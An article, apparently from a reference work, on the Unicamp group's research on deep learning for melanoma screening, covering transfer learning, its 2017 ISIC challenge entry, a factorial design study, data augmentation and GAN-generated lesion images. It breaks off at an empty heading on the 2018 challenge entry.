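# Sandra Avila and the Unicamp group's research on deep learning for melanoma screening

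## Melanoma screening and the aims of the Unicamp group

Since 2014, a research group at the University of Campinas (Unicamp), a public university in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, has built and tested computer systems that classify images of skin lesions. The main task is to distinguish melanoma, the most aggressive form of skin cancer, from the moles and other benign lesions that resemble it. Sandra Avila, a computer scientist at the university's Institute of Computing, and Eduardo Valle, of its School of Electrical and Computer Engineering, lead the work. Their students are first authors on most of the papers.

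### Melanoma, dermoscopy and triage

Melanoma accounts for 1% of skin cancers but 75% of skin cancer deaths, according to American Cancer Society figures cited by Menegola, Fornaciali and colleagues (2017) in *Knowledge Transfer for Melanoma Screening with Deep Learning*. In Brazil, its share of cases is nearer 3%, according to *Digital diagnosis*, an article in Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine of São Paulo's state research funder. Early detection matters most for the patient. In an interview that the Brazilian news site F3 Notícias relayed from Unicamp's newspaper, Avila put the chance of cure at 97% in the early stages and 14% once the lesion has begun to grow, itch and bleed.

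A doctor usually starts with the naked eye and the ABCDE checklist. According to a Rio Times report on the Unicamp work, the letters stand for asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours, a diameter above six millimetres, and evolution over time. In dermoscopy, the doctor looks through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens that reveals structures the naked eye misses, such as the mesh of pigment in a mole, or streaks and globules whose arrangement helps to distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions. Reading these patterns takes long practice, and even an expert's reading is provisional until a pathologist has examined the tissue. A photograph taken through a dermatoscope is called a dermoscopic image, and an ordinary close-up is called a clinical image.

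Screening, or triage, determines only who needs to see a specialist, while diagnosis determines what a lesion is. A triage tool can therefore be useful even if it flags many harmless lesions, as long as it misses very few melanomas. Correio da Manhã (2025) describes a Brazilian screening scheme, unconnected with Unicamp, in which a tool flagged suspicious moles, dermatologists reviewed them, and the health service then called those patients in.

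### How a classifier is trained and scored

An image classifier computes a score from the pixels of a picture, in this case a score for melanoma. A deep neural network does this in many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. To set the weights, a training program runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

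A network with millions of weights can end up fitting the quirks of its training images, so only images from outside the training set give a fair test. Researchers with small collections often use cross-validation, in which they split the collection into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Information about the test images can easily leak into training. In *Towards Automated Melanoma Screening*, Fornaciali, Carvalho and colleagues (2016) kept all images of one patient's case in the same part, because a second photograph of a test lesion among the training images would reveal the lesion's diagnosis. They also warned that researchers who repeatedly adjust the settings after looking at the test results end up tuning the system to the test.

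Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also misleading when one class is rare. Fornaciali and colleagues point out that with 20 melanomas and 80 other lesions, a program that calls everything benign is 80% accurate. Two other measures show the failure. The program's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it flags, is 0%, and its specificity, the share of benign lesions it clears, is 100%.

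Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate both depend on a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but also sets off more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The group usually evaluates its models by their AUC, which does not determine which threshold a clinic should use and does not change with how rare the disease is.

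Melanoma's rarity matters a great deal in practice, though. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity examines 10,000 lesions, of which 1% are melanomas.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

The system finds 90 of the 100 melanomas and raises 1,980 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are right. That rate would be far too low for diagnosis but is more acceptable for triage, since specialists would see about a fifth of the lesions and find one melanoma in every 23. The trade publication Medizinonline reports that specialists remove roughly six to eight lesions for each melanoma they find, and general practitioners 17 or more. Those figures count operations on lesions that a doctor had already picked out, whereas a triage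 alarm leads only to a second examination. The ten melanomas the system misses are a more serious problem than the false alarms, because those patients would be wrongly reassured.

### From visual words to transfer learning

The group's first melanoma paper, *Statistical Learning Approach for Robust Melanoma Screening* (Fornaciali, Avila and colleagues, 2014), used a "bag of visual words" rather than deep learning. This method samples small patches from all over the image, matches each to the nearest entry in a vocabulary of typical patches, and counts the matches. A conventional classifier then classifies the image from these counts. The group used BossaNova, a refinement from Avila's earlier work that also records how far the patches lie from each vocabulary entry. The method reached an AUC of 93.7% on 747 images, 187 of them melanomas.

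That is higher than the overall AUCs in the group's next papers, probably because the dataset was small and easy. Two years later, Fornaciali and colleagues themselves called any machine-learning result on fewer than a thousand samples "suspicious, to say the least".

The same shortage affected deep learning, because networks of that period worked best with hundreds of thousands of images and most melanoma collections held under a thousand. The group has used transfer learning to address this since 2015, beginning with a master's thesis by Micael Carvalho. The early layers of an image network tend to detect edges, textures and other features common to all pictures, and only the later layers specialise. A developer can therefore take a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, and adapt it to skin lesions. One method, which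 takes less computation, keeps the old weights fixed and trains only a new final classifier on the lesions. Another, called fine-tuning, continues training through the whole network, so the old weights also adjust to the new task.

In 2016 Fornaciali and colleagues compared older methods with a deep network on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection of about a thousand cases. A classical bag of visual words, rebuilt from another team's paper, scored an AUC of 81.2%, BossaNova scored 84.6%, and a network pretrained on ImageNet and left frozen scored 89.3%. The network also ran in minutes, while the older methods took days. But this comparison left out the lesions that the Atlas grades as hard to diagnose. The network's AUC fell to 79.0% on a set that included them and to 50.0%, no better than chance, on the hard lesions alone.

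The rebuilt method did not come near the 91.1% its inventors had reported, even after the Unicamp team spent more than a year looking for errors. The team thought the most likely cause was a selection of images that the original paper had not specified. It took this as evidence that results in the field were effectively irreproducible, and published its own code.

By then the open question was how best to do transfer learning. Afonso Menegola worked on this with Fornaciali, and the 2017 study by Menegola and colleagues compared six starting points for one network design, VGG-M. These included training from scratch, pretraining on 35,000 photographs of retinas (a medical task, so presumably closer to skin), pretraining on ImageNet, and pretraining on ImageNet and then retinas. They also varied the labels, because it is not obvious how to classify basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less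 deadly skin cancer. They grouped it with melanoma in a "malignant" class, left it out, or made it a third class. For each setting they split the Atlas's dermoscopic images in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves, and did this five times. The table gives the AUCs in per cent.

| Starting point | Malignant vs. benign | Melanoma vs. benign | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
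| No transfer | 76.0 | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| Retinas, frozen | 72.8 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| Retinas, fine-tuned | 76.0 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet, frozen | 79.1 | 77.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 82.5 | 80.9 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet, then retinas, fine-tuned | 78.8 | 80.9 | 81.8 |

Pretraining on everyday photographs worked better than pretraining on medical images, which surprised the team. Pretraining on retinal images gave no improvement over training from scratch. An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Towards Automated Melanoma Screening* (Menegola, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2016), suggested that adding a retina stage all but "erased" what the network had gained from ImageNet. The 2017 results do not support that: double transfer, from ImageNet to retinas to melanoma, ties with ImageNet alone in one column and trails it by two to four points in the others. The two papers used different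 scores and training settings, so comparing them does not show why the penalty shrank. ImageNet is about thirty times larger than the retina set, and its size may explain more of its advantage than its subject matter does.

A deeper network, VGG-16, raised the best Atlas result to 84.5%, an average of three pairwise AUCs in the three-class version. For melanoma against benign lesions alone, the AUC was 83.5%. On the second dataset, from the 2016 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which maintains a public archive of lesion images, VGG-16 reached 80.7%, comparable to the 80.2% to 82.6% scored by the three leading entries. At the threshold used for the published figures, however, its sensitivity was 47.6%, meaning it missed more than half of the melanomas. The challenge winner's sensitivity was only slightly higher, at 50.7%. A lower threshold would have caught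 more melanomas but also produced more false alarms.

Performance again fell sharply with difficulty. With VGG-M, the AUC for melanoma against benign lesions was 93.0% on the cases that the Atlas grades as easy, 79.6% on the medium ones and 56.6% on the hard ones, which made up a quarter of the collection. Menegola and colleagues concluded that a practical system should aim for "referability" instead of diagnosis. It would refer to the doctor every lesion that it confidently scores as melanoma and every lesion on which its confidence is low. This seems sensible, but it relies on the network having low confidence on the lesions it gets wrong, which the study did not test.

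In the same year, the team won the melanoma classification part of the ISIC Challenge. Other students then led new lines of work, which Avila (2021) described in a talk, *7 Years at the Vanguard of Skin Lesion Analysis*. Fábio Perez worked on data augmentation and the choice of network, Alceu Bissoto worked on synthetic images and bias in the datasets, and Levy Chaves worked on ways to pretrain networks without labels. Unicamp lists Chaves as a doctoral student of both Avila and Valle. On the medical side, Flávia Vasques Bittencourt of the Federal University of Minas Gerais co-authored several of the early papers.

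### What the group said its systems were for

The group stated early on that its aim was triage. Fornaciali and colleagues wrote in 2016 that automated methods were still too inaccurate for a definitive diagnosis but might soon help decide which patients to refer. They were thinking of rural, isolated or poor communities that cannot keep a specialist full time. "The idea isn't to replace doctors, but to offer a diagnostic support tool," Avila told Pesquisa FAPESP, adding that entire towns in the Brazilian countryside have neither dermatologists nor dermatoscopes.

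The lack of dermatoscopes in such towns matters because the same article puts the system's success rate above 90% on dermoscopic images but at only 70% on mobile-phone pictures. In the interview that F3 Notícias relayed, Avila proposed using a phone with a dermoscopic lens attached in health posts without a dermatologist, with a doctor always making the final decision. NovoEste's *SUS e Einstein desenvolvem IA para identificação de doenças de pele* (2026) describes another tool for primary care, an offline app from Brazil's health ministry and the Einstein hospital. It is still under study and is aimed largely at infections such as leishmaniasis and leprosy.

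The group's best-known number, 86%, also comes from the interview. F3 Notícias called it "precision" and The Rio Times called it "accuracy". It is almost certainly not precision in the technical sense, which is the share of alarms that are correct (4% in the example above). It is probably an AUC, because the article compares it with an average of 67% for 157 dermatologists, and Avila's 2021 slides label that 67% as an AUC. Bissoto explained in the interview that the 86% came from a public set of images with known diagnoses and did not necessarily describe a real situation. Avila cautioned readers not to conclude that the machine was better than the doctors. The interview most likely dates from 2019, because it mentions a fourth consecutive research award from Google, and the group's own website, the Robust Melanoma Screening project, lists awards for 2016 to 2019.

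Pesquisa FAPESP does not name the measure behind its "above 90%" either. It reports that the software needed more work before doctors could have it, partly because the training images came mostly from white populations. The team had been blunter with other specialists in its report on the 2018 ISIC Challenge, *Deep-Learning Ensembles for Skin-Lesion Segmentation, Analysis, Classification* (Bissoto, Perez and colleagues, 2018), which noted that real-world performance was "still far from ideal" even for the coarse task of separating melanoma from everything else.

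## The 2017 challenge win and the experiment that tested its design choices

In early 2017 the group entered the ISIC Challenge as "RECOD Titans", after RECOD, its laboratory at Unicamp. Codella, Gutman and colleagues (2018) report in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* that the organisers supplied 2,000 labelled dermoscopic images for training, 150 for validation and 600 for the final test. Each team's system had to score every image for melanoma and for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The other lesions were benign moles. Teams saw their validation scores immediately on a public leaderboard, but learned their test scores only after the deadline.

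### Building the entry

*RECOD Titans at ISIC Challenge 2017* (Menegola, Tavares and colleagues, 2017) describes the entry in unusual detail, including approaches that failed. The rules allowed outside data, so the team began by collecting as much as it could. It used six sources: the challenge images, the ISIC Archive (over 13,000 images), the Atlas, the Dermofit library (1,300), the IRMA set (747) and PH2 (200 images from Porto). It then dropped images that had no diagnosis or whose labels might conflict with the challenge's.

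The team found two problems in the ISIC Archive. The first was a suspiciously large cluster of benign lesions, all from patients recorded as 15 years old. Removing it slightly improved validation scores. The team did not explain why, but a network may learn to recognise a large block of similar images by their lighting or camera, and the group later studied such spurious correlations directly. The second problem was near-duplicates, both within the Archive and between the Archive and the challenge set. There were enough to inflate the team's internal validation scores, so the team put all copies of a lesion in either the training set or the validation set. After these steps, 9,640 images remained.

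A smaller set of 7,544 images, drawn only from the challenge, the Archive and the Atlas, existed because the other data arrived late. When the team added them, the leaderboard AUC for melanoma dropped sharply, even though the team's internal validation consistently favoured the larger set. Dermofit contains many carcinomas, which may have confused networks that had to learn them as "not melanoma". The drop may also have been partly noise, because the official validation set held only 30 melanomas, and moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUC by 3.3 points. The team could not settle the question and trained models on both sets.

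The team chose ResNet-101 and Inception-v4, both much deeper than the VGG networks of its earlier studies, and fine-tuned versions already trained on ImageNet. RECOD had only half a dozen suitable graphics processors for more than 60 students. The team managed only because a Paris laboratory that was hosting Valle lent it more and because the competition fell in the Brazilian summer holidays.

The team had no time for systematic comparisons, so it tested most ideas one after another, training more than a hundred models. Combining deeper networks with more data helped most. Test-time augmentation, which averages the scores for several randomly altered copies of a test image, also helped. Larger images, extra weight for the rarer classes and a training schedule that began with the easy lesions brought no gain. Adding the patient's age and sex gave inconsistent results.

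The final system combined six Inception networks, three trained on the larger set and three on the smaller one, with a ResNet trained on the smaller set. Two support vector machines (SVMs) then classified the images from the seven models' scores. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training examples. One SVM separated melanoma from everything else, and the other did the same for keratosis. This technique, called stacking, gives the more informative models more influence on the result. But the team had trained the SVMs on its internal validation images, so it could no longer use those images to check the stacked system and had to rely on the leaderboard.

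### The result

The entry ranked first of 23 for melanoma, with an AUC of 87.4%. It ranked third for keratosis (94.3%) and third on the average of the two (90.8%). In the separate segmentation task, which required outlining the lesion and was new to the team, the team came fifth with a Jaccard score of 0.754. This score is the area shared by the predicted and expert outlines, divided by the total area they cover.

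At the challenge's default threshold of 0.5, Codella and colleagues measured a melanoma sensitivity of 54.7% and a specificity of 95.0% for the RECOD entry, so it missed 53 of the 117 melanomas in the test set. The entry with the best average AUC had a slightly lower AUC for melanoma, 86.8%, but it found 73.5% of the melanomas at the same threshold, with a specificity of 85.1%. With a lower threshold, the RECOD system could have found 89% of the melanomas at a specificity of 59.0%, or 95% at a specificity of 39.5%.

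### Nine choices on five test sets

The team acknowledged that its wish to win the challenge had tempered its scientific rigour. In the next study, *Data, Depth, and Design* (2017), Valle, Fornaciali and colleagues tested which of the team's design choices had mattered.

The study used a full factorial design, which tests every combination of a few fixed options for each choice. Nine choices with two options each give 2⁹ = 512 configurations. The team scored each configuration on five test sets, for 2,560 trials in all. Every option therefore appears in half the trials, alongside every setting of the other choices. This design also reveals interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another.

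One test set was an internal split of the team's pooled data. Two more were the official validation and test images of the 2017 challenge. The last two were the Atlas's dermoscopic images and its clinical images of the same cases. The team now kept the Atlas out of training. The score was the average of the AUCs for melanoma and keratosis.

To measure how much each choice affected the results, the team used analysis of variance. This method adds up the squared distances of all results from their overall mean, then divides that sum among the choices, their interactions, and a residual that neither explains. If the average results of a choice's two options differ by *d*, and there are *N* trials, the choice accounts for *N*(*d*/2)² of the sum. The team applied the method to the logit of the AUC, log(AUC/(1 − AUC)), which fits the statistical assumptions better than the raw percentage. The table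 gives each choice's share of the variation due to design, excluding the residual and the effects of the test set. Interactions account for the rest.

| Choice | Better option vs. worse option | Average AUC (%) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pooled sources vs. challenge images only | 85 vs. 81 | 46 |
| Test-time augmentation | 50 altered copies vs. none | 84 vs. 82 | 12 |
| Resolution before cropping | 598 vs. about 300 pixels | 84 vs. 82 | 5 |
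| SVM on top of each network | Without vs. with | 84 vs. 83 | 4 |
| Segmentation as extra input | Without vs. with | 84 vs. 83 | 2 |
| Network | ResNet-101 vs. Inception-v4 | 84 vs. 83 | 1 |
| Length of training | Full vs. about half | 83 vs. 83 | under 1 |
| Input normalisation | Default vs. subtracting each image's mean | 83 vs. 83 | under 1 |
| Training augmentation | Default vs. customised | 83 vs. 83 | not significant |

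Training data had the largest effect, but the shares make its lead look bigger than it was because they grow with the square of the difference. Pooling the data raised AUC by about four points and test-time augmentation raised it by about two, so pooling's share is roughly four times as large. The pooled set held about 12,000 images, six times as many as the challenge set, and Valle and colleagues attributed the gain to the amount of data. But the pooled images also came from more clinics and cameras, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

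A choice that accounted for little of the variation in this experiment could still matter in others. Both networks were strong, and a comparison with the older VGG might have shown a larger effect from the choice of network. The best network also depended on the data. Inception averaged 86% with the pooled set and 80% with the challenge images alone, and the interaction between network and data accounted for 8% of the variation, more than most single choices did.

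Contrary to what the team had believed during the competition, resolution had a modest effect and the SVM layer reduced performance. The experiment tested an SVM attached to a single network, not the stacking SVM that combined the seven models in the winning entry. Segmentation also reduced performance, which surprised the team because other groups had reported gains from it. The full experiment tested only one way of using segmentation, which added three layers to merge the lesion outline with the colour channels before the image reached the pretrained network. This method had looked more promising in preliminary tests than multiplying the image by the outline mask, and the team warned that the negative result depended on that choice.

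The choice of test set mattered far more than any of these effects, explaining 75% of the total variation. Averaged over all 512 configurations, the AUC was 96% on the internal split, which came from the same sources as the pooled training data, and 66% on the Atlas's clinical images, which were of a different kind from most of the training images. That is a gap of 30 points, while the most valuable design choice made a difference of four. A single published AUC is therefore a poor guide to how a system would perform in a health post that has no dermatoscope.

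Every configuration in this experiment started from ImageNet weights, so it could not measure the value of transfer learning. A second factorial experiment compared ImageNet weights with random ones. It dropped the SVM and segmentation but kept the other seven design choices. Over 2⁸ × 5 = 1,280 trials, transfer learning explained 62.8% of the variation due to design. Everything else, including the sixfold increase in lesion images, explained at most 37.2%, so starting from ImageNet weights mattered more than the extra images.

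### Tuning on the test set

The same results let the team quantify the mistake it had warned against in 2016, which was to compare designs on the test set and then publish the best score. Some of that score is luck, because the winning design happens to suit those particular images. Valle and colleagues called this "hyperoptimizing on test" and admitted that they often did it themselves.

They simulated two late entries to the 2017 challenge. For the blind entry, they picked the 32 best configurations on their internal split and used the official validation images to decide how many to average. They settled on 15 and scored that ensemble once on the official test images. For the privileged entry, they used the test images to choose both the configurations and the ensemble size.

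| AUC (%) | Melanoma | Keratosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best actual entries, 2017 | 87.4 | 96.5 | 91.1 |
| Blind simulation | 89.5 | 96.7 | 93.1 |
| Tuned on the test images | 91.6 | 97.0 | 94.3 |

For melanoma, tuning on the test images added 2.1 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place in the actual challenge, even though no network had trained on those images. The simulation included only one round of experiments with two options per choice. A real project may go through dozens of rounds, so the team expected the inflation in published work to be larger. This is a good argument for competitions with hidden test sets. However, hiding the test set does not help if it resembles the training data, and judging by the 75% figure, that problem appears to be much bigger.

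### Why the team recommended averaging random models

A full factorial experiment is far too expensive for most laboratories. The usual alternative is to tune one choice at a time, comparing two options and keeping the better one. For nine choices this takes only 18 experiments. The team simulated this method 100 times for each pairing of a tuning set with a test set, starting from a random configuration and taking the choices in random order. The final scores varied widely, so the result of tuning this way depends a good deal on the starting point.

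The team got steadier results by averaging the predictions of randomly chosen configurations. Very small ensembles were erratic, but after about a dozen models both the score and its variation settled. Averaging clearly beat taking the most confident prediction, probably because models built in different ways make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. The method also needs no test labels, which removes the chance of tuning on them. The team therefore advises anyone who cannot run a full experiment to train a dozen or so reasonable models and average their predictions.

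The condition "reasonable" matters because every option in the study was one a competent team might have picked. The challenge shows what can go wrong otherwise. Codella and colleagues averaged the scores of all 23 entries and got a melanoma AUC of 87.2%, just below that of the RECOD entry alone. At the default threshold, this average found only 21.4% of the melanomas, probably because the teams' scores were on different scales. An SVM that learned how to weight the entries reached an AUC of 89.2%, but it needed labelled test images for training.

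The group used ensembles again in its 2018 entry, and a separate study by Perez compared 13 augmentation scenarios.

### Pre-training and model choice since 2021

Because transfer learning mattered so much, the group's later work on design concentrated on the starting network. ImageNet pre-training normally uses human labels such as "cat" or "teapot". Self-supervised pre-training does without them. In SimCLR, one of the best-known methods, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to give the two copies similar outputs and different photographs dissimilar ones. If *z* is the output for one copy, *z*⁺ the output for its partner and *zₖ* the outputs for the other images in the batch together with the partner, training minimises

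−log [ exp(*z*·*z*⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(*z*·*zₖ*/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss penalises close mismatches.

In *An Evaluation of Self-Supervised Pre-Training for Skin-Lesion Analysis*, Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2021) compared five self-supervised methods with ordinary ImageNet pre-training, using a ResNet-50 and 14,805 training images from the 2019 ISIC collection. SimCLR scored an AUC of 95.6% on the validation images, compared with 94.8% for the baseline, although the team had tuned the baseline more thoroughly. Three of the other four methods scored slightly below the baseline, so pre-training without labels does not always improve results.

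The team then tested SimCLR on five test sets, four of them from outside the training source, including the Atlas and PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs. Models that started from self-supervised pre-training tended to have higher AUCs and, more noticeably, results that varied less from run to run. The benefit was clearest with only 148 training images, especially when the team added a second round of contrastive training on the lesion images before fine-tuning. The reduced variation is valuable in itself because a laboratory with 148 images normally trains on its one small collection and never sees how different the result could have been with another.

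By 2023 developers could choose among dozens of pretrained networks, and fine-tuning them all takes a lot of computation. A "transferability score" is meant to predict which one will do best. The pretrained network processes the new images once, and the score measures how well its outputs already fit the new labels. In *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023) tested seven of these scores on skin lesions, breast tissue and brain scans. They trained 2,250 models to measure how well ten networks performed, then compared the true ranking with the predicted one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On the ISIC 2019 lesions, the best score had a tau of only 0.33, and four of the seven had negative values. One score reached 0.91 on PAD-UFES-20, but the team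 suspected that having just two classes had inflated the result. They advised practitioners not to rely on these scores yet.

*Back to the Basics on Predicting Transfer Performance*, by Chaves, Valle and colleagues (2024), widened the test to 13 scores and 11 datasets and added an obvious baseline, the network's published accuracy on ImageNet. Only two of the 13 scores were competitive with it. A statistical model that combined several scores did better than any one of them, but nearly every method, including ImageNet accuracy, performed worst on the three medical datasets. Chaves, Verdun and colleagues (2026) followed with a journal paper on the same subject, in *Benchmarking Transfer Learning*.

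Other researchers have since objected, in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026), that the 2023 study ranked networks by balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, while most transferability scores aim to predict plain accuracy. The scores' failure might therefore come from the measure and not from the medical images. The 2024 study weakens this objection, because it used plain accuracy and still found medical data the hardest. A larger comparison, *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025), similarly found that none of 23 scores did consistently well in over 42,000 experiments. A simple check, labelling each image by its nearest neighbours among the network's outputs, worked better.

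Developers of dermatology "foundation models" instead pretrain one large network on skin images for many tasks. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PanDerm, which learned from 2.1 million unlabelled dermoscopic images, clinical images, crops from whole-body photographs, and microscope images of tissue. The network learned to predict features of image parts hidden during training. On most of the team's diagnostic datasets, PanDerm beat networks pretrained on everyday photographs, often with 10% to 30% of the usual labelled images. It also ranked first on melanoma images from seven outside centres. In a test with 41 clinicians, its suggestions raised their accuracy on dermoscopic images from 69% to 80%.

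In 2017, pretraining on retinal photographs did not help the Unicamp group. PanDerm used about sixty times as many images, and they showed skin, so the two results do not conflict. Together, they suggest that specialised pretraining helps when the images are both relevant and plentiful.

PanDerm has kept its lead in at least one outside comparison. *Multimodal, Multi-Disease Medical Imaging Foundation Model (MerMED-FM)* (2025) reports an AUC of 94.7% for PanDerm on PAD-UFES-20 and 93.0% for the paper's own model, which covers several medical specialties. Combining models can still help. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), an ensemble scored 0.75 at predicting whether a lesion had hurt, compared with 0.61 for PanDerm, but the two scored almost the same at predicting whether it had grown.

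Recent studies still find a gap between test sets. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on the Atlas had an AUC of 83.3% on Atlas images but 67.3% on ISIC 2020 images. Newer pre-training does not remove this gap. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) compared a conventional skin-cancer network with two dermatology foundation models and a general-purpose one, and found a large drop in performance when the images came from a different source. The difference between skin tones was smaller and did not consistently favour either group.

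PanDerm's own evidence on skin tone is limited. Its developers found stable overall accuracy across tones but said that checking properly for bias requires more than overall accuracy. In the two Australian cohorts that supplied its whole-body photographs, about 95% or more of the participants had European ancestry. At Unicamp, Eduarda Gavião is now working on self-supervised learning for lesions on black skin, under Avila and Bissoto, according to Avila's university page.

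## Stretching scarce data with altered and synthetic images

A good starting network reduces the number of labelled lesions a classifier needs, but the group still had far fewer than it wanted. In 2018 its students tried to get more out of a small collection by altering the real images and generating new ones. Altering images took little effort and worked well. Generated images also seemed to help at first, but most of the gain disappeared when the group tested them more carefully.

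### Altering real images

Data augmentation slightly alters each training image every time the network processes it, which makes the original pixels harder to memorise. The changes must preserve the diagnosis. A flipped or rotated melanoma is still a melanoma, but it is less obvious how far one can distort its outline or colours.

In *Data Augmentation for Skin Lesion Analysis* (2018), Perez, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared 13 scenarios, including one with no augmentation. They fine-tuned the networks Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 on the 2,000 training images of the 2017 ISIC Challenge, ran every setup six times, and measured the AUC for melanoma on the challenge's 600 test images.

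The same scenario performed best for all three networks. It combined random crops that kept 40% to 100% of the image, affine changes (rotation, slanting and resizing), flips, and shifts in saturation, contrast, brightness and hue. The average AUC was 88.2% with ResNet, 87.9% with DenseNet and 85.4% with Inception. The group's winning 2017 entry had scored 87.4% with seven networks and up to 9,640 training images.

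This comparison slightly favours the later study, because the 2017 team had to submit without knowing its test results. The four-part scenario had the highest validation AUC for every network, so choosing it did not depend on the test images. But choosing ResNet for the headline figure did, and the lead is only 0.8 points. It is safer to conclude that one well-augmented network with 2,000 images roughly matched the winning ensemble, which is still impressive.

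More elaborate changes did not help. Warping the image looked promising by itself, but adding it to the four standard changes lowered the AUC, as did overwriting part of the image with noise. The team also devised a way to mix two lesions. A program cut out part of one lesion, matched its colours to another lesion, blurred the edges and pasted it on top. The team labelled the result a melanoma if either lesion was one. Mixing did worse than the other augmentations, and Perez and colleagues suspected that the mixed images lost relevant features of both lesions. The labelling rule may also have hurt performance, since the pasted part could cover the area that made the lower lesion recognisable as a melanoma.

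Augmentation at test time mattered at least as much as augmentation in training. Averaging predictions over 64 altered copies of an image, or over 144 crops, beat a single prediction in every scenario. When the team trained on smaller random subsets, augmentation in training alone helped little or not at all, and below 500 images it made the results worse. Augmentation in both training and testing clearly helped with 500 images or more. With it, Inception did better when trained on 500 images than on 2,000 without any augmentation, and the other two networks did better with 1,000 than with 2,000 unaugmented.

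Perez and colleagues concluded that augmentation can sometimes be more effective than new data. That holds when the new images come from the same collection and the baseline uses no augmentation. It does not conflict with the group's factorial experiment, in which pooling data from several sources was the most valuable choice. Perez and colleagues also noted that a network can benefit from both augmentation and new data.

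### Drawing a lesion from a map

Altered copies never show a lesion that the network has not already seen. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is meant to supply new ones. Its generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image, and its discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. In the original design, training looks for

min*G* max*D*  E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

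where *x* is a real image and E stands for an average. Adjusting *D* to raise this sum makes it better at separating real images from generated ones. Adjusting *G* to lower the sum makes the generated images harder to separate.

By 2018, synthetic images of skin lesions could fool specialists. In *Generating Highly Realistic Images of Skin Lesions with GANs*, Baur, Albarqouni and Navab (2018) mixed 30 synthetic lesions with 50 real ones and asked three dermatologists to tell which were real. The dermatologists got between 52% and 59% right, less than the 62.5% they would have scored by calling every image real. But Baur and colleagues left open whether synthetic images give a classifier information that the real ones lack.

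Bissoto, Perez and colleagues in the Unicamp group took up that question in the same year, in *Skin Lesion Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They noticed that PGAN, the design Baur's team had used, placed the diagnostic structures of a lesion without proper criteria. PGAN starts from random noise, so it has no information about where a streak or a globule belongs. They therefore gave the generator a plan of the lesion to fill in.

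The plan consisted of two maps. A semantic map labelled every pixel as skin, lesion without special structures, padding at the edge of the picture, or one of five dermoscopic patterns (pigment network, negative network, streaks, milia-like cysts and globules). An instance map divided the lesion into superpixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels whose edges follow hairs and borders. The 2018 ISIC Challenge had made these maps possible by publishing 2,594 images on which specialists had marked the five patterns, superpixel by superpixel.

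The team then used pix2pixHD, a GAN that translates one kind of image into another, to turn each plan into a 1024×512-pixel picture. Three discriminators processed the picture at full, half and quarter resolution, so that training corrected both the overall shape and the fine texture. For comparison, the team also trained a PGAN, which begins with 4×4-pixel images and adds layers until it reaches 256×256. They modified it so that they could choose whether it generated a benign lesion or a melanoma.

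To find out whether the images were useful, the team trained an Inception-v4 classifier ten times on each of several training sets and tested it on 900 dermoscopic images from the Atlas.

| Training images | Number | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,346 | 83.4 |
| pix2pixHD, both maps | 2,346 | 82.0 |
| pix2pixHD, semantic map only | 2,346 | 78.1 |
| PGAN | 2,346 | 73.3 |
| Real + pix2pixHD, both maps | 4,692 | 82.8 |
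| Real + pix2pixHD, semantic map only | 4,692 | 82.6 |
| Real + PGAN | 4,692 | 83.7 |
| Real + twice as many PGAN images | 7,038 | 83.6 |
| Real + pix2pixHD (both maps) + PGAN | 7,038 | 84.7 |

A classifier trained only on pix2pixHD images came within 1.4 points of one trained on real lesions, so the synthetic images contained diagnostic information. Most of that information was probably not new, because the training set had only 2,346 plans, one per real image, and each synthetic lesion was apparently a second rendering of a lesion already in the real data. Adding the synthetic images to the real ones lowered the AUC slightly.

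Only the mixture of real images and both kinds of synthetic images clearly beat the baseline, by 1.3 points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0025), but this was the best of five mixtures, and the team compared all five on the test set. According to the paper's list of datasets, PGAN was trained on about 16,500 real images, counting any duplicates, while the baseline classifier was trained on 2,346. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra real images, which influenced the classifier indirectly through PGAN. This effect may be small, since PGAN images on their own added only 0.3 points, but a fair test would have trained the baseline on the same real images.

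### The 2018 challenge entry

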